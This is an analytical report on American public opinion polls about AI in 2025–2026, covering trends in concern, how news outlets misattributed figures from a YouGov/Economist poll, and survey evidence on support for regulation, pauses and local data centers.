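People were much more hopeful about some uses of AI than about others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about seven areas in its spring survey and six in the summer. Medical research was the only one of the 13 in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. Opinion was fairly close on government services, with 24% positive and 31% negative. Views were most negative on children's safety online (11% positive, 61% negative) and personal privacy (6% positive, 69% negative). Gottfried and colleagues found much the same on privacy, with 71% expecting AI to make their personal information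 less secure and 3% more secure.

Americans were hopeful about AI in medical research but divided on its use in health care as a whole. Quinnipiac found that 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, while 43% expected the reverse. That question covers uses as different as finding a new drug and having a chatbot handle a patient.

People reported milder effects from AI so far than they predicted for the future. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters said AI hadn't made much difference in their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users, about half the public, how the tools affected them. As a share of all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 6% said chatbots helped their relationships and 7% said chatbots hurt them.

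People's trust in AI depended heavily on the task. In YouGov's survey at the start of April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Quinnipiac asked a stricter question about accuracy, which was how much of the time people could trust what AI told them, and 21% said most or almost all of the time.

Many Americans were also critical of how businesses and political parties handle AI. Quinnipiac found that 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, but the largest group, 39%, said neither could do a good job.

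### Did Americans turn against AI?

Polls that word their questions differently can't show a trend, but Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have each repeated questions on AI in the same or nearly the same words.

| Share of adults who said | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
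| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | | | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 54% | 64% |
| Concerned AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac, employed adults) | | | 24% | | 21% | 30% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Pew) | | | | 64% | | 71% |
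| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | | | | | 73% | 79% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 56% | 70% |

Opinion became more negative between 2025 and 2026 on most of these questions. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points, which is too large a rise to be sampling error but overstates how many people changed sides. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose eight points, from 54% to 62%. Some of the 11-point increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion about AI for the first time.

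Quinnipiac also found that the share of respondents who said AI's development was led by people or organizations that did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell by eight points. Trust in the information AI provides hardly changed.

The 39% in Gallup's longer series is up sharply from 31% in 2025, but it only returns opinion to where it was in 2023, after two years of improvement. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the last year but was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The figures from Quinnipiac's question about people's own jobs also dipped between 2023 and 2026, but the 2026 figure is clearly above the 2023 one.

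Gallup's respondents cooled toward AI even though they did not think less of its abilities. Since 2023, the share saying that AI drives a car worse than people do has fallen by seven points, and the shares saying it gives worse financial and medical advice have fallen by six and five points. Most of those who changed their minds now rate it about equal to people.

On Pew's question about concern and excitement, nothing much has happened for three years. The big change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT's release, when the share who were more concerned than excited jumped by 14 points. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%. Excitement has been just as flat, with about one in ten more excited than concerned. (Pew's 2021 question referred to AI "computer programs," but the 2022 result was almost identical.)

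This weakens Alberto's argument, based on a long list of polls, that pessimism about AI "has not reversed or plateaued" and that every available measure shows the same trend. Alberto correctly cites Pew's rise from 37% to 50% between 2021 and 2025, but all of that rise had happened by 2023. Answers to Gallup's question about harm even became less pessimistic between 2023 and 2025. The case for a collapse in opinion is much stronger for data centers than for AI in general, and most of Alberto's examples with large swings are about data centers.

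Differences between the questions help explain why Pew's figure held steady while Quinnipiac's rose. Pew offers three answers, so its results change only when people switch from one to another. A person who was uneasy about AI in 2023 and is frightened of it now counts as "more concerned than excited" both times. Pew also asked about concern, while Quinnipiac asked about expected harm. Someone who worried that AI might do harm can come to expect that it will, without changing their answer to Pew.

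The polls' findings were most consistent on jobs. All three pollsters found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce employment had grown, by amounts ranging from 6 points in Gallup's survey to 14 in Quinnipiac's. Semafor notes that only 6% of Gallup's respondents thought AI would add jobs over the next decade.

### Little movement around the May poll

These polls don't show a sudden change in opinion in the spring of 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's interviews, 42% of respondents in February and March expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 39% in June and July. That difference could easily be due to chance.

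YouGov's results were also steady. According to Draeger, 45% of Americans in February expected AI's effects on the economy to be negative and 17% expected them to be positive. In the follow-up poll, the figures were 41% and 17%. In February, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, and 64% did at the start of April. The May poll's 71% therefore seems to reflect an opinion most people already held, and there is no sign that a burst of bad news produced it.

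### Older questions about speed

None of the long-running series includes a question about pace, so they can't show whether more people think AI is moving too fast than did in 2025. Earlier pollsters did ask about speed, but they asked how fast AI should be developed rather than how fast it was moving. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

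In that question, respondents could choose speed only by accepting mistakes too. The December 2025 Fox News poll offered a better reason for speed, which was staying ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters still favored careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked about speed and regulation together and found that nearly three-quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development.

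These figures are close to the May poll's 71%, but they measure a view that is easier to agree with. In Fox News polls, about 80% of voters wanted a careful approach to AI in December, and 59% said in January that its use was moving too quickly. Unless opinion changed much between the two polls, at least a fifth of voters wanted care without thinking that AI was already moving too fast.

### Hope beside worry

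YouGov's follow-up poll included five statements without naming their sources. Two came from Pope Leo XIV, two from the heads of AI companies, and one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity.

| Statement, in brief | Adapted from | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | Pope Leo XIV | 83% |
| AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can imagine yet | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% |
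| People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% |
| AI will change jobs as new technologies always have | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% |
| If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 22% |

In the poll, 65% of respondents agreed with Pichai's statement, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. These figures are not directly comparable, because the pace question let people choose between opposing views, while each statement presented only one. YouGov's own experiment in Britain showed that presenting only one view can raise agreement considerably. Still, respondents did not agree with everything, as half of them rejected Yudkowsky's statement.

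The statements are also less optimistic than they first seem. Pichai doesn't say that the new ways of doing things will be good, so someone who fears AI could agree with his whole statement. Someone could also accept Altman's comparison and still expect layoffs, because new technologies have destroyed jobs as well as created them. The pope's statement about suffering is the only one that plainly recommends using AI, and it includes a condition.

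Many people seem to be both hopeful and worried about AI. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both excited and concerned. In its survey at the start of April, YouGov let people pick as many feelings as they liked. "Cautious" was the most common choice at 54%, followed by "concerned" at 47% and "skeptical" at 38%. Another 31% chose "curious", and "hopeful" and "scared" tied at 23%.

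"Caution" fairly describes much of what these polls found. People who are cautious about a technology may well use it, expect some good from it and want it to arrive more slowly.

### Is America unusual?

Alberto writes that Americans are turning against AI more than people in any other country. The polls in the compilation can't show this, because they include only Americans. A fair comparison would need to ask the same question in several countries at about the same time. Even then, translation could skew the results. Within one language, YouGov's results moved by 15 points after a change that included replacing "equally positive and negative" with "neither". A middle answer that sounds slightly more inviting in Italian or Korean could make people in those countries look calmer about AI than they are.

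"Turning" also implies change, so the survey would have to be repeated to test it. A country can be more negative about AI than its neighbors without having become more negative. By Pew's measure of concern, Americans are wary of AI but no warier than they were in 2023.

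## How the press reported the poll

Some of the first coverage of the May poll was accurate. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), published three days after the interviews ended, follows YouGov's article closely and correctly gives the share of pessimists as 51%. Errors appeared over the following days, when news sites combined the poll with other surveys and mixed up their figures.

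### How the figures got mixed up

An article on the technology site TechRadar drew on the May poll, YouGov's February poll, Quinnipiac's March poll and a piece by Axios. The body of the article correctly credits Quinnipiac with the finding that 51% of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected. But the summary at the top puts that figure beside the May poll's 71% without naming Quinnipiac, so anyone who read only the summary would think both came from the same poll.

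In the article *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* on the news site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2026) attributed the 51% outright to the YouGov poll. Çelebi also made the opposite mistake, crediting Quinnipiac with two February results from YouGov (2026), that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that 35% trusted it. Quinnipiac's own figure on jobs was 70%.

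| Claim | Source according to TechRadar | Source according to Çelebi | Actual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% say AI is moving faster than they expected | Quinnipiac, but only in the text | YouGov | Quinnipiac, March |
| 63% expect fewer jobs, 35% trust AI | YouGov | Quinnipiac | YouGov, February |
| 80% would not work for an AI supervisor | None given | Unclear | Quinnipiac, March |
| Americans "are not rejecting AI outright" | Tamilla Triantoro | Tamilla Triantoro | Chetan Jaiswal |
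| "AI hate wave" | Axios | Axios | Axios |

Çelebi probably worked from TechRadar's article rather than from the polls. Both articles say that 55% of lower-income families worry about their jobs, but YouGov's figure is 56%. Both also credit Triantoro with a remark that the Quinnipiac University Poll attributes to Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the same university. Two writers are unlikely to have made both mistakes independently. TechRadar is unlikely to have copied from Çelebi, because Çelebi attributes the 51% and the 63% to the wrong pollsters and TechRadar attributes them correctly.

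The one-point slip on lower-income families hardly matters. The wrong 51% does, because it credits YouGov with asking a question it didn't ask.

### Surprise is not disapproval

Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how the speed of AI's development compared with what they had expected. Of these, 51% said it was faster, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. If Quinnipiac's 51% and YouGov's 71% both describe the same public, at least 20% of adults think AI is moving too fast without finding it faster than they had expected.

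The results by age also suggest that the two questions measure different things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 54% of adults born in 1997 or later and 54% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) said AI was moving faster than they had expected. In the May poll, people aged 65 and over were 15 points more likely than adults under 30 to say "too fast." Each generation is a small part of Quinnipiac's sample, so the poll could have missed a modest age gap, but older people's stronger objection to the pace doesn't seem to come from greater surprise.

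This mistake is easy to miss because the May poll's results also include a 51%, the share who are pessimistic about AI's long-term impact. Other polls have also found 71% for different questions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports a May Gallup survey in which 71% opposed a data center in their area. Vox's *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. An article about the AI backlash that mentions "71%" without a source could be referring to any of these three polls.

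### Claims without a question behind them

TechRadar's line about low-paid people losing out and high earners benefiting matches no question in the May poll. Çelebi's version, in which high earners and technology companies "are perceived to benefit more," sounds even more like a survey result.

IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) presents the same idea more carefully, next to the poll's figure of 56% for lower-income families. It attributes the idea to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, so readers can see that it is one expert's interpretation. Persily says that disruption "has winners and losers" and that many Americans aren't convinced they will be among the winners.

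TechRadar also writes that Americans worry about whether governments and regulators can keep up with AI. That may well be true, and Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but YouGov published no question about it in May. A headline saying that 71% "want AI slowdown" would also misreport the poll, because saying that AI is moving too fast is not the same as asking for it to slow down.

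### The "AI hate wave"

The best-known phrase from that week's coverage came from neither YouGov nor *The Economist*. On May 17, the news site Axios published Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, which reports the May poll correctly, including the shares of Republicans and Democrats who said "too fast." The poll is only one part of its case, which also includes:

- a commencement speech in Florida at which graduates booed a real estate executive, Gloria Caulfield, for calling AI "the next Industrial Revolution"
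- a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI
- other YouGov polling, in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years
- a record number of canceled data center projects in the first quarter of 2026

Axios also quotes Morgan Stanley analysts, who called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on the industry, particularly on data centers.

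A day later, The Donut's *AI backlash is building across America* (2026) repeated the 71% figure and credited it correctly. It also mentioned the rise from 34% and the booing. The day after that, PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, described a "genuine wave of 'AI hate'" and said 70% of people under 30 had negative attitudes toward AI, whereas Pew and Gallup both found just under half.

The press was already using the word "hate" to describe Americans' views of AI before the May poll gave it a new figure to report. *Politico* published "Americans hate AI. Which party will benefit?" in December 2025, and *Fortune* published "People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats" (Angelo, 2026) in March.

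Below its headline, Axios uses milder words, such as "backlash" and "disdain." In a "reality check," it also reports that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

### How strong is the evidence for hate?

The rise from 34% to just over 50% is less impressive compared with Pew's and Gallup's results, which were about the same in 2026 as in 2023. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a comparison that starts in spring 2023 could include some of the jump Pew found in the months after ChatGPT's release.

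Eighteen percent of young people said they were hopeful, and many of the other 82% may be cautious rather than hostile. Caution was the feeling that adults of all ages chose most often in YouGov's April survey.

The boos and the canceled projects show that some people feel strongly, but not how many. Entrepreneur reports that 20 projects were canceled in the first quarter, but people who fight a data center may care more about their electricity bills than about AI. Violence is an even poorer guide to public opinion, because an attack is evidence only of the attacker's views. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes how someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS."

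A better test is to ask a random sample of people how bad they think AI is. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compares five surveys. Roser used only surveys with randomly selected respondents, which excludes the May poll. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In one, an October survey by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% said it was "extremely good."

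The word "hate" might describe the one American in six who calls AI extremely bad for society. That answer is not quite the same as hatred, but it is about as close as the published polls come. This minority is still easily large enough to fill town meetings and boo speakers. In Pew's latest survey, 37% chose the middle answer, which doesn't suggest widespread hatred.

Fear may be the better word. Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Mentioning that threat in the question probably increased the figure, and only 22% in YouGov's follow-up poll agreed that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Still, 38% in the Quinnipiac poll said they were "very concerned," which is a lot for such an extreme danger.

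### The case that the hostility is real

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the public's dislike of AI is more than the usual suspicion of new things. Americans have usually welcomed new information technology. A 1999 Pew survey found very favorable views of computers and the internet, and in 2015, when social media was still fairly new, 71% said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said a negative one.

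Krugman gives several reasons why AI is different. AI companies themselves warned that it would destroy jobs, partly, he thinks, to impress investors. Employers and search engines push it on people who didn't ask for it. Data centers make its downsides visible. People had also lost faith in technology companies, and they associate AI with a few very rich men.

Several of these are complaints about the industry more than the technology, and by Krugman's account, goodwill toward technology companies had gone by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. So some of the hostility in current polls is older than the chatbots. That hostility is still real, but its age suggests that people might have greeted the same technology more warmly if other companies had been selling it. Because some people have little choice about using AI, Krugman's point about unwanted AI also weakens the common reply to the "hate"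 headlines that people can't dislike AI very much if so many use it.

### The case for ambivalence

Vox replied to Politico's article in December by arguing that Americans feel "unease and ambivalence" about AI, not hate. In a recent poll by Blue Rose Research, 40% of respondents were optimistic about AI and 36% were pessimistic. Navigator found that 49% of voters viewed AI favorably and 41% unfavorably. Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI.

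The first of these results looks very different from the May poll, in which 25% were optimistic and 51% pessimistic. About 24% took neither side in each poll, so the gap isn't due to a larger share of undecided people. Opinion may have worsened in five months, but YouGov asked about AI's long-term impact on society, which may have brought to mind more problems than a general question about AI would. The Gallup result is weaker evidence of favorable views of AI than it seems, because people can want their country to lead in a technology they dislike, as many do with nuclear weapons.

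When polls differ this much, writers can easily find support for either view. secondraven gives another example from 2025, when Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. Later writers also found both hope and worry in the same polls. In *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, Weimer (2026) draws partly on the follow-up poll to describe the public as "caught between AI's promises and pitfalls."

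The political scientist Andy Hall accepts that people dislike AI but doubts that they care much about it. In a post that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), he cites a survey in which AI ranked only 29th among Americans' most important issues. He compares AI to social media, which Americans have viewed negatively for ten years but which he thinks has prompted no meaningful political action. Social media had violent extremists too, including the person who opened fire at YouTube's headquarters.

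Hall and Krugman can both be right about the polls. Krugman's history shows that Americans dislike AI more than they disliked earlier technologies, and Hall's shows that dislike can last for years without changing much. They disagree about politics. Krugman thinks the backlash already has major consequences, while Hall expected a "real populist backlash" once unemployment moved by about two percentage points and people blamed AI. A month after its "hate wave" headline, Axios printed the same prediction in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

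Hall was writing in May, and Americans have since grown more worried about AI. In September, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a report on a new poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The report's title is a fairer summary than "hate wave" because it includes both the hope and the growing worry.

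### What *The Economist* made of it

*The Economist* sponsored the May poll but did not use the 71% figure in that week's cover editorial on AI, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The editorial reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will make it harder to find work and that nearly a third fear for their own jobs. It doesn't name the pollster, but the figures match Quinnipiac's 70% and 30%. A companion article, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), also opens with figures from other surveys, including one in which people put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22% on average.

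IWB Blog (2026) quotes the editorial and then repeats the "seven in ten" figure without naming the pollster. Readers who know that The Economist has its own poll could easily assume that the figure came from that poll.

The editorial argues that AI has not yet destroyed many jobs but that governments should prepare in case it does. It draws a lesson from trade with China, which put perhaps 2 million Americans out of work between 1999 and 2011. That is no more than the country's layoffs in a typical month, yet anger over the losses helped Donald Trump win office. White-collar workers have more political influence than the factory workers who lost their jobs then, so even a small number of layoffs could set off a backlash against AI.

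The magazine argues that deliberately slowing AI is not "a wise path to choose" because the technology could bring greater wealth and progress against disease. It would rather tax unusually high profits, land and inheritances, insure workers against a fall in wages and help them retrain. It also considers giving the public a stake in AI companies, which might make the benefits easier for voters to see.

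By the summer, The Economist was covering the backlash as a subject of its own. The cover of its June 27 issue showed a robot with a spear through its head and the words "The AI backlash is only getting started." The issue included an article titled "Democrats and Republicans agree: AI is scary" (The Economist, 2026). The summary of the magazine's podcast episode *Voters are turning on AI* describes a backlash spreading across the West and, much as the magazine had before, calls on governments to share AI's benefits as widely as possible.

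## Whether people who say AI is too fast want it regulated

The May poll can't show whether the 71% wanted AI regulated, because YouGov published no question about policy. Other surveys suggest that most of them did. In March, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If both figures describe the same public, at least 45% of adults hold both views, which is 63% of those who said "too fast." The true share is probably higher.

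The two views also tend to go together. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to hold each, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. But "regulation" could mean a safety test or a complete halt, and support depends heavily on which a pollster offers and what the alternative is.

### How many want more regulation

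Quinnipiac's 74% was up from 69% in April 2025, partly because fewer people had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share rose only from 82% to 85%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also let people say that the government had done too much. In June and July, 8% chose that answer, 22% said about the right amount and 68% said too little. The 68% was up from 65% in the spring, a change that could easily be due to chance.

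*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a much higher figure from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Only 54% said the US government should create rules for AI companies, while 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules and 16% would let each company write its own. The 97% therefore seems to include people who would be content without any new laws.

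*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll in which 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the same poll, 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for it, and 51% gave the federal government as much. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, however, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public.

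### From broad goals to a pause

In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control and protecting US workers should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both goals and on promoting innovation, but differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. People could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up to achieve any one of them.

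Support for particular safety rules is just as broad. Verasight found that 89% of adults would require AI companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk.

A March survey by Ipsos came closer to measuring what the 71% wanted. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. But 76% also agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advances. At least 42% must have agreed with both, so many people who want AI to slow down seem to expect to have to adapt to it anyway.

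In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined two measures, so the result doesn't show how popular either would be alone. The pause would also last only until a new federal body set safety rules, so people who mainly wanted rules had a reason to support the proposal.

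For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters three choices between approaches to advanced AI. One approach, "guardrails", meant mandatory safety and security standards. Another was a ban on building more powerful systems until research had proved them safe, which closely resembles a pause.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
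| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The 68% figure can still be accurate. Many voters apparently want rules most but would accept a pause if the alternative were no regulation, so they count as supporters in a poll that offers only a pause.

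If likely voters resemble other adults, these results also mean that at least half of the people who say AI is moving too fast would rather have development continue under rules than stop. Even if everyone in the 21% who preferred a ban to guardrails also said AI was moving too fast, they would make up only about 30% of the people who say so. Including the 13% who were unsure would raise that share to about 48%.

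### Data centers

Local data centers are the part of the AI industry that most people want to stop. In the follow-up poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026) found that 60% of adult citizens would oppose a new data center in their community and 24% would support one. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed and 24% in favor in March, and Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a later Fox News poll in which 70% were opposed.

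Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center," while YouGov described data centers as buildings for storing and transmitting data. Mentioning AI seems to have made little difference, since opposition among people with an opinion was 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and 71% in YouGov's.

Some of this opposition is the usual reluctance to live near a large industrial building. In the follow-up poll, 60% opposed a new data center in their own community, while 48% said new data centers were bad for the country. At least a fifth of the local opponents therefore did not say they were bad for the country.

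When Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI was not on the list, so the answers can't show how common that reason was.

The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that concern about AI is part of why people oppose data centers. Given a choice between keeping new data centers out of their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose to keep them out. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had guardrails, which 47% preferred. The guardrails covered things like safety, transparency and retraining for workers, none of which would lower electricity bills or save water. Some opponents may have been worried about AI itself, or the word "guardrails" may have sounded reassuring.

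### What happens when a question names a cost

Rules could slow AI down, and opponents of strict regulation often warn that this would help China. Most people still choose caution when a question mentions these drawbacks. The table below uses the wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the December Fox News poll, and the Gallup and Fox News surveys described above.

| What the question set against rules or caution | Chose rules or caution | Chose the alternative |
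|---|---|---|
| Developing AI as quickly as possible (Vigers and Lall) | 80% | 9% |
| Promoting innovation (Balara) | 80% | 19% |
| Staying ahead of countries like China (Fox News) | 80% | 20% |
| Helping American companies develop AI quickly (AI Policy Institute) | 69% | 19% |
| Slower American development and more government influence over companies (AI Policy Institute) | 59% | 23% |
| Limits on American companies while China continues without any (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 26% |

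Support was lowest when the AI Policy Institute spelled out the objections. It gave voters arguments for and against eight proposals, and 55% to 71% supported each one. When it asked people whether they agreed with three statements that mentioned no drawbacks, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," 82% to 86% agreed. The objections probably account for some of this gap, but they can't account for all of it, because the proposals and the statements covered different things.

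Mentioning China may affect which voters prefer caution more than how many do. In the December Fox News poll, which mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer a slower pace. In May, when Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, the pattern reversed, with 88% of the oldest voters and 66% of the youngest choosing protection. About 80% of all voters chose the cautious option in both polls.

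Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offers a likely explanation. In June, 56% of people aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of adults under 30. Among all adults, 43% said so, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 79% that Gallup found on a similar question. Most Americans want the country to lead in AI, but many don't feel strongly about it.

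That may be why most voters in an April Change Research survey preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. The survey covered 2,702 registered voters, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Agreeing on rules with other countries could slow AI without giving rivals an advantage, but Americans are divided on whether to do so. In the May Fox News poll, 51% favored coordinating with other countries and 49% favored acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently.

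For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their opinions. Some proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people in areas such as hiring or health care. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating these systems convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still wanted the systems to pass a government test before use. Because everyone saw the arguments, the survey can't show how many people changed their minds after reading them, but it does show that people can take the drawbacks of regulation seriously and still want rules.

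A seven-country experiment found a more modest preference for safety. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people, 2,012 of them in the United States, pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them isolate the effect of each one.

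People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This looks much weaker than the 80% in ordinary polls, partly because of how the experiment works. If the features varied independently, both proposals had the same aim in about half of the pairs, so people couldn't choose between safety and innovation. In the other half, they would have chosen safety about 62% of the time. The preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries. The experiment suggests that when safety is one of several features of a law, it doesn't outweigh everything else.

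None of these questions mentioned higher prices or slower medical progress. Mentioning a delay in new treatments might reduce support for rules more than mentioning competition with China does, because medical research is where people most expect AI to help. Pollsters could check this with a split-ballot experiment that adds "even if that delays new medical treatments" to one version of a question about mandatory safety tests. Mentioning prices might instead increase support for rules, since electricity costs are already a common reason for opposing data centers.

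### Do advocacy groups get higher numbers?

Groups that want stricter rules sponsored many of these polls, but their results are not consistently higher than other pollsters'. The AI Policy Institute found in 2024 that 77% of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's list of polls, while Quinnipiac's figure on regulation was 74%. The institute also found that 75% preferred a careful approach over a race for powerful AI, while Fox News found 80% for caution. On safety tests before release, the institute's June figure was 71%, lower than the 79% that the University of Maryland found for a similar rule.

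Polls for sponsors with different interests also got similar results. The think tank that sponsored Gallup's survey wants the United States to compete hard in AI, yet 80% of respondents put safety rules ahead of speed. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.

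The demand for a pause has the least independent evidence of public support. Besides the 68% from Data for Progress, Public Citizen lists a 2025 poll by another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies had proved it safe. The AI Policy Institute found that only 21% preferred a ban to guardrails, a result unlikely to reflect a pro-industry bias because the institute also favors regulation.

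Advocates' summaries can be more slanted than the polls they cite. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment," but most of the polls on its list asked about rules for AI, and people can want both the rules and the technology.

### Does AI decide votes?

Few people mention AI when pollsters ask what matters most to them. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July survey that asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy came first at 29%, followed by government ethics and reform at 9% and immigration at 7%. The report lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them.

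In Gallup's monthly series *Most Important Problem*, people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. From April into the fall, never more than 1% named advances in computers and technology. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

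Many more people express concern about AI when the pollster brings it up. In the Fox News poll, 40% called federal action on AI regulation "extremely" urgent. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that in polling by Blue Rose Research, AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Open questions may understate concern about AI, because a pollster would probably count a worry about layoffs as an answer about the economy and a worry about electricity bills as one about the cost of living.

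Whether AI became more important to voters during 2026 depends on the measure. Gallup's series shows no rise, while Blue Rose found AI gaining importance quickly. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't measure how much AI matters to their own votes.

### Wide but shallow?

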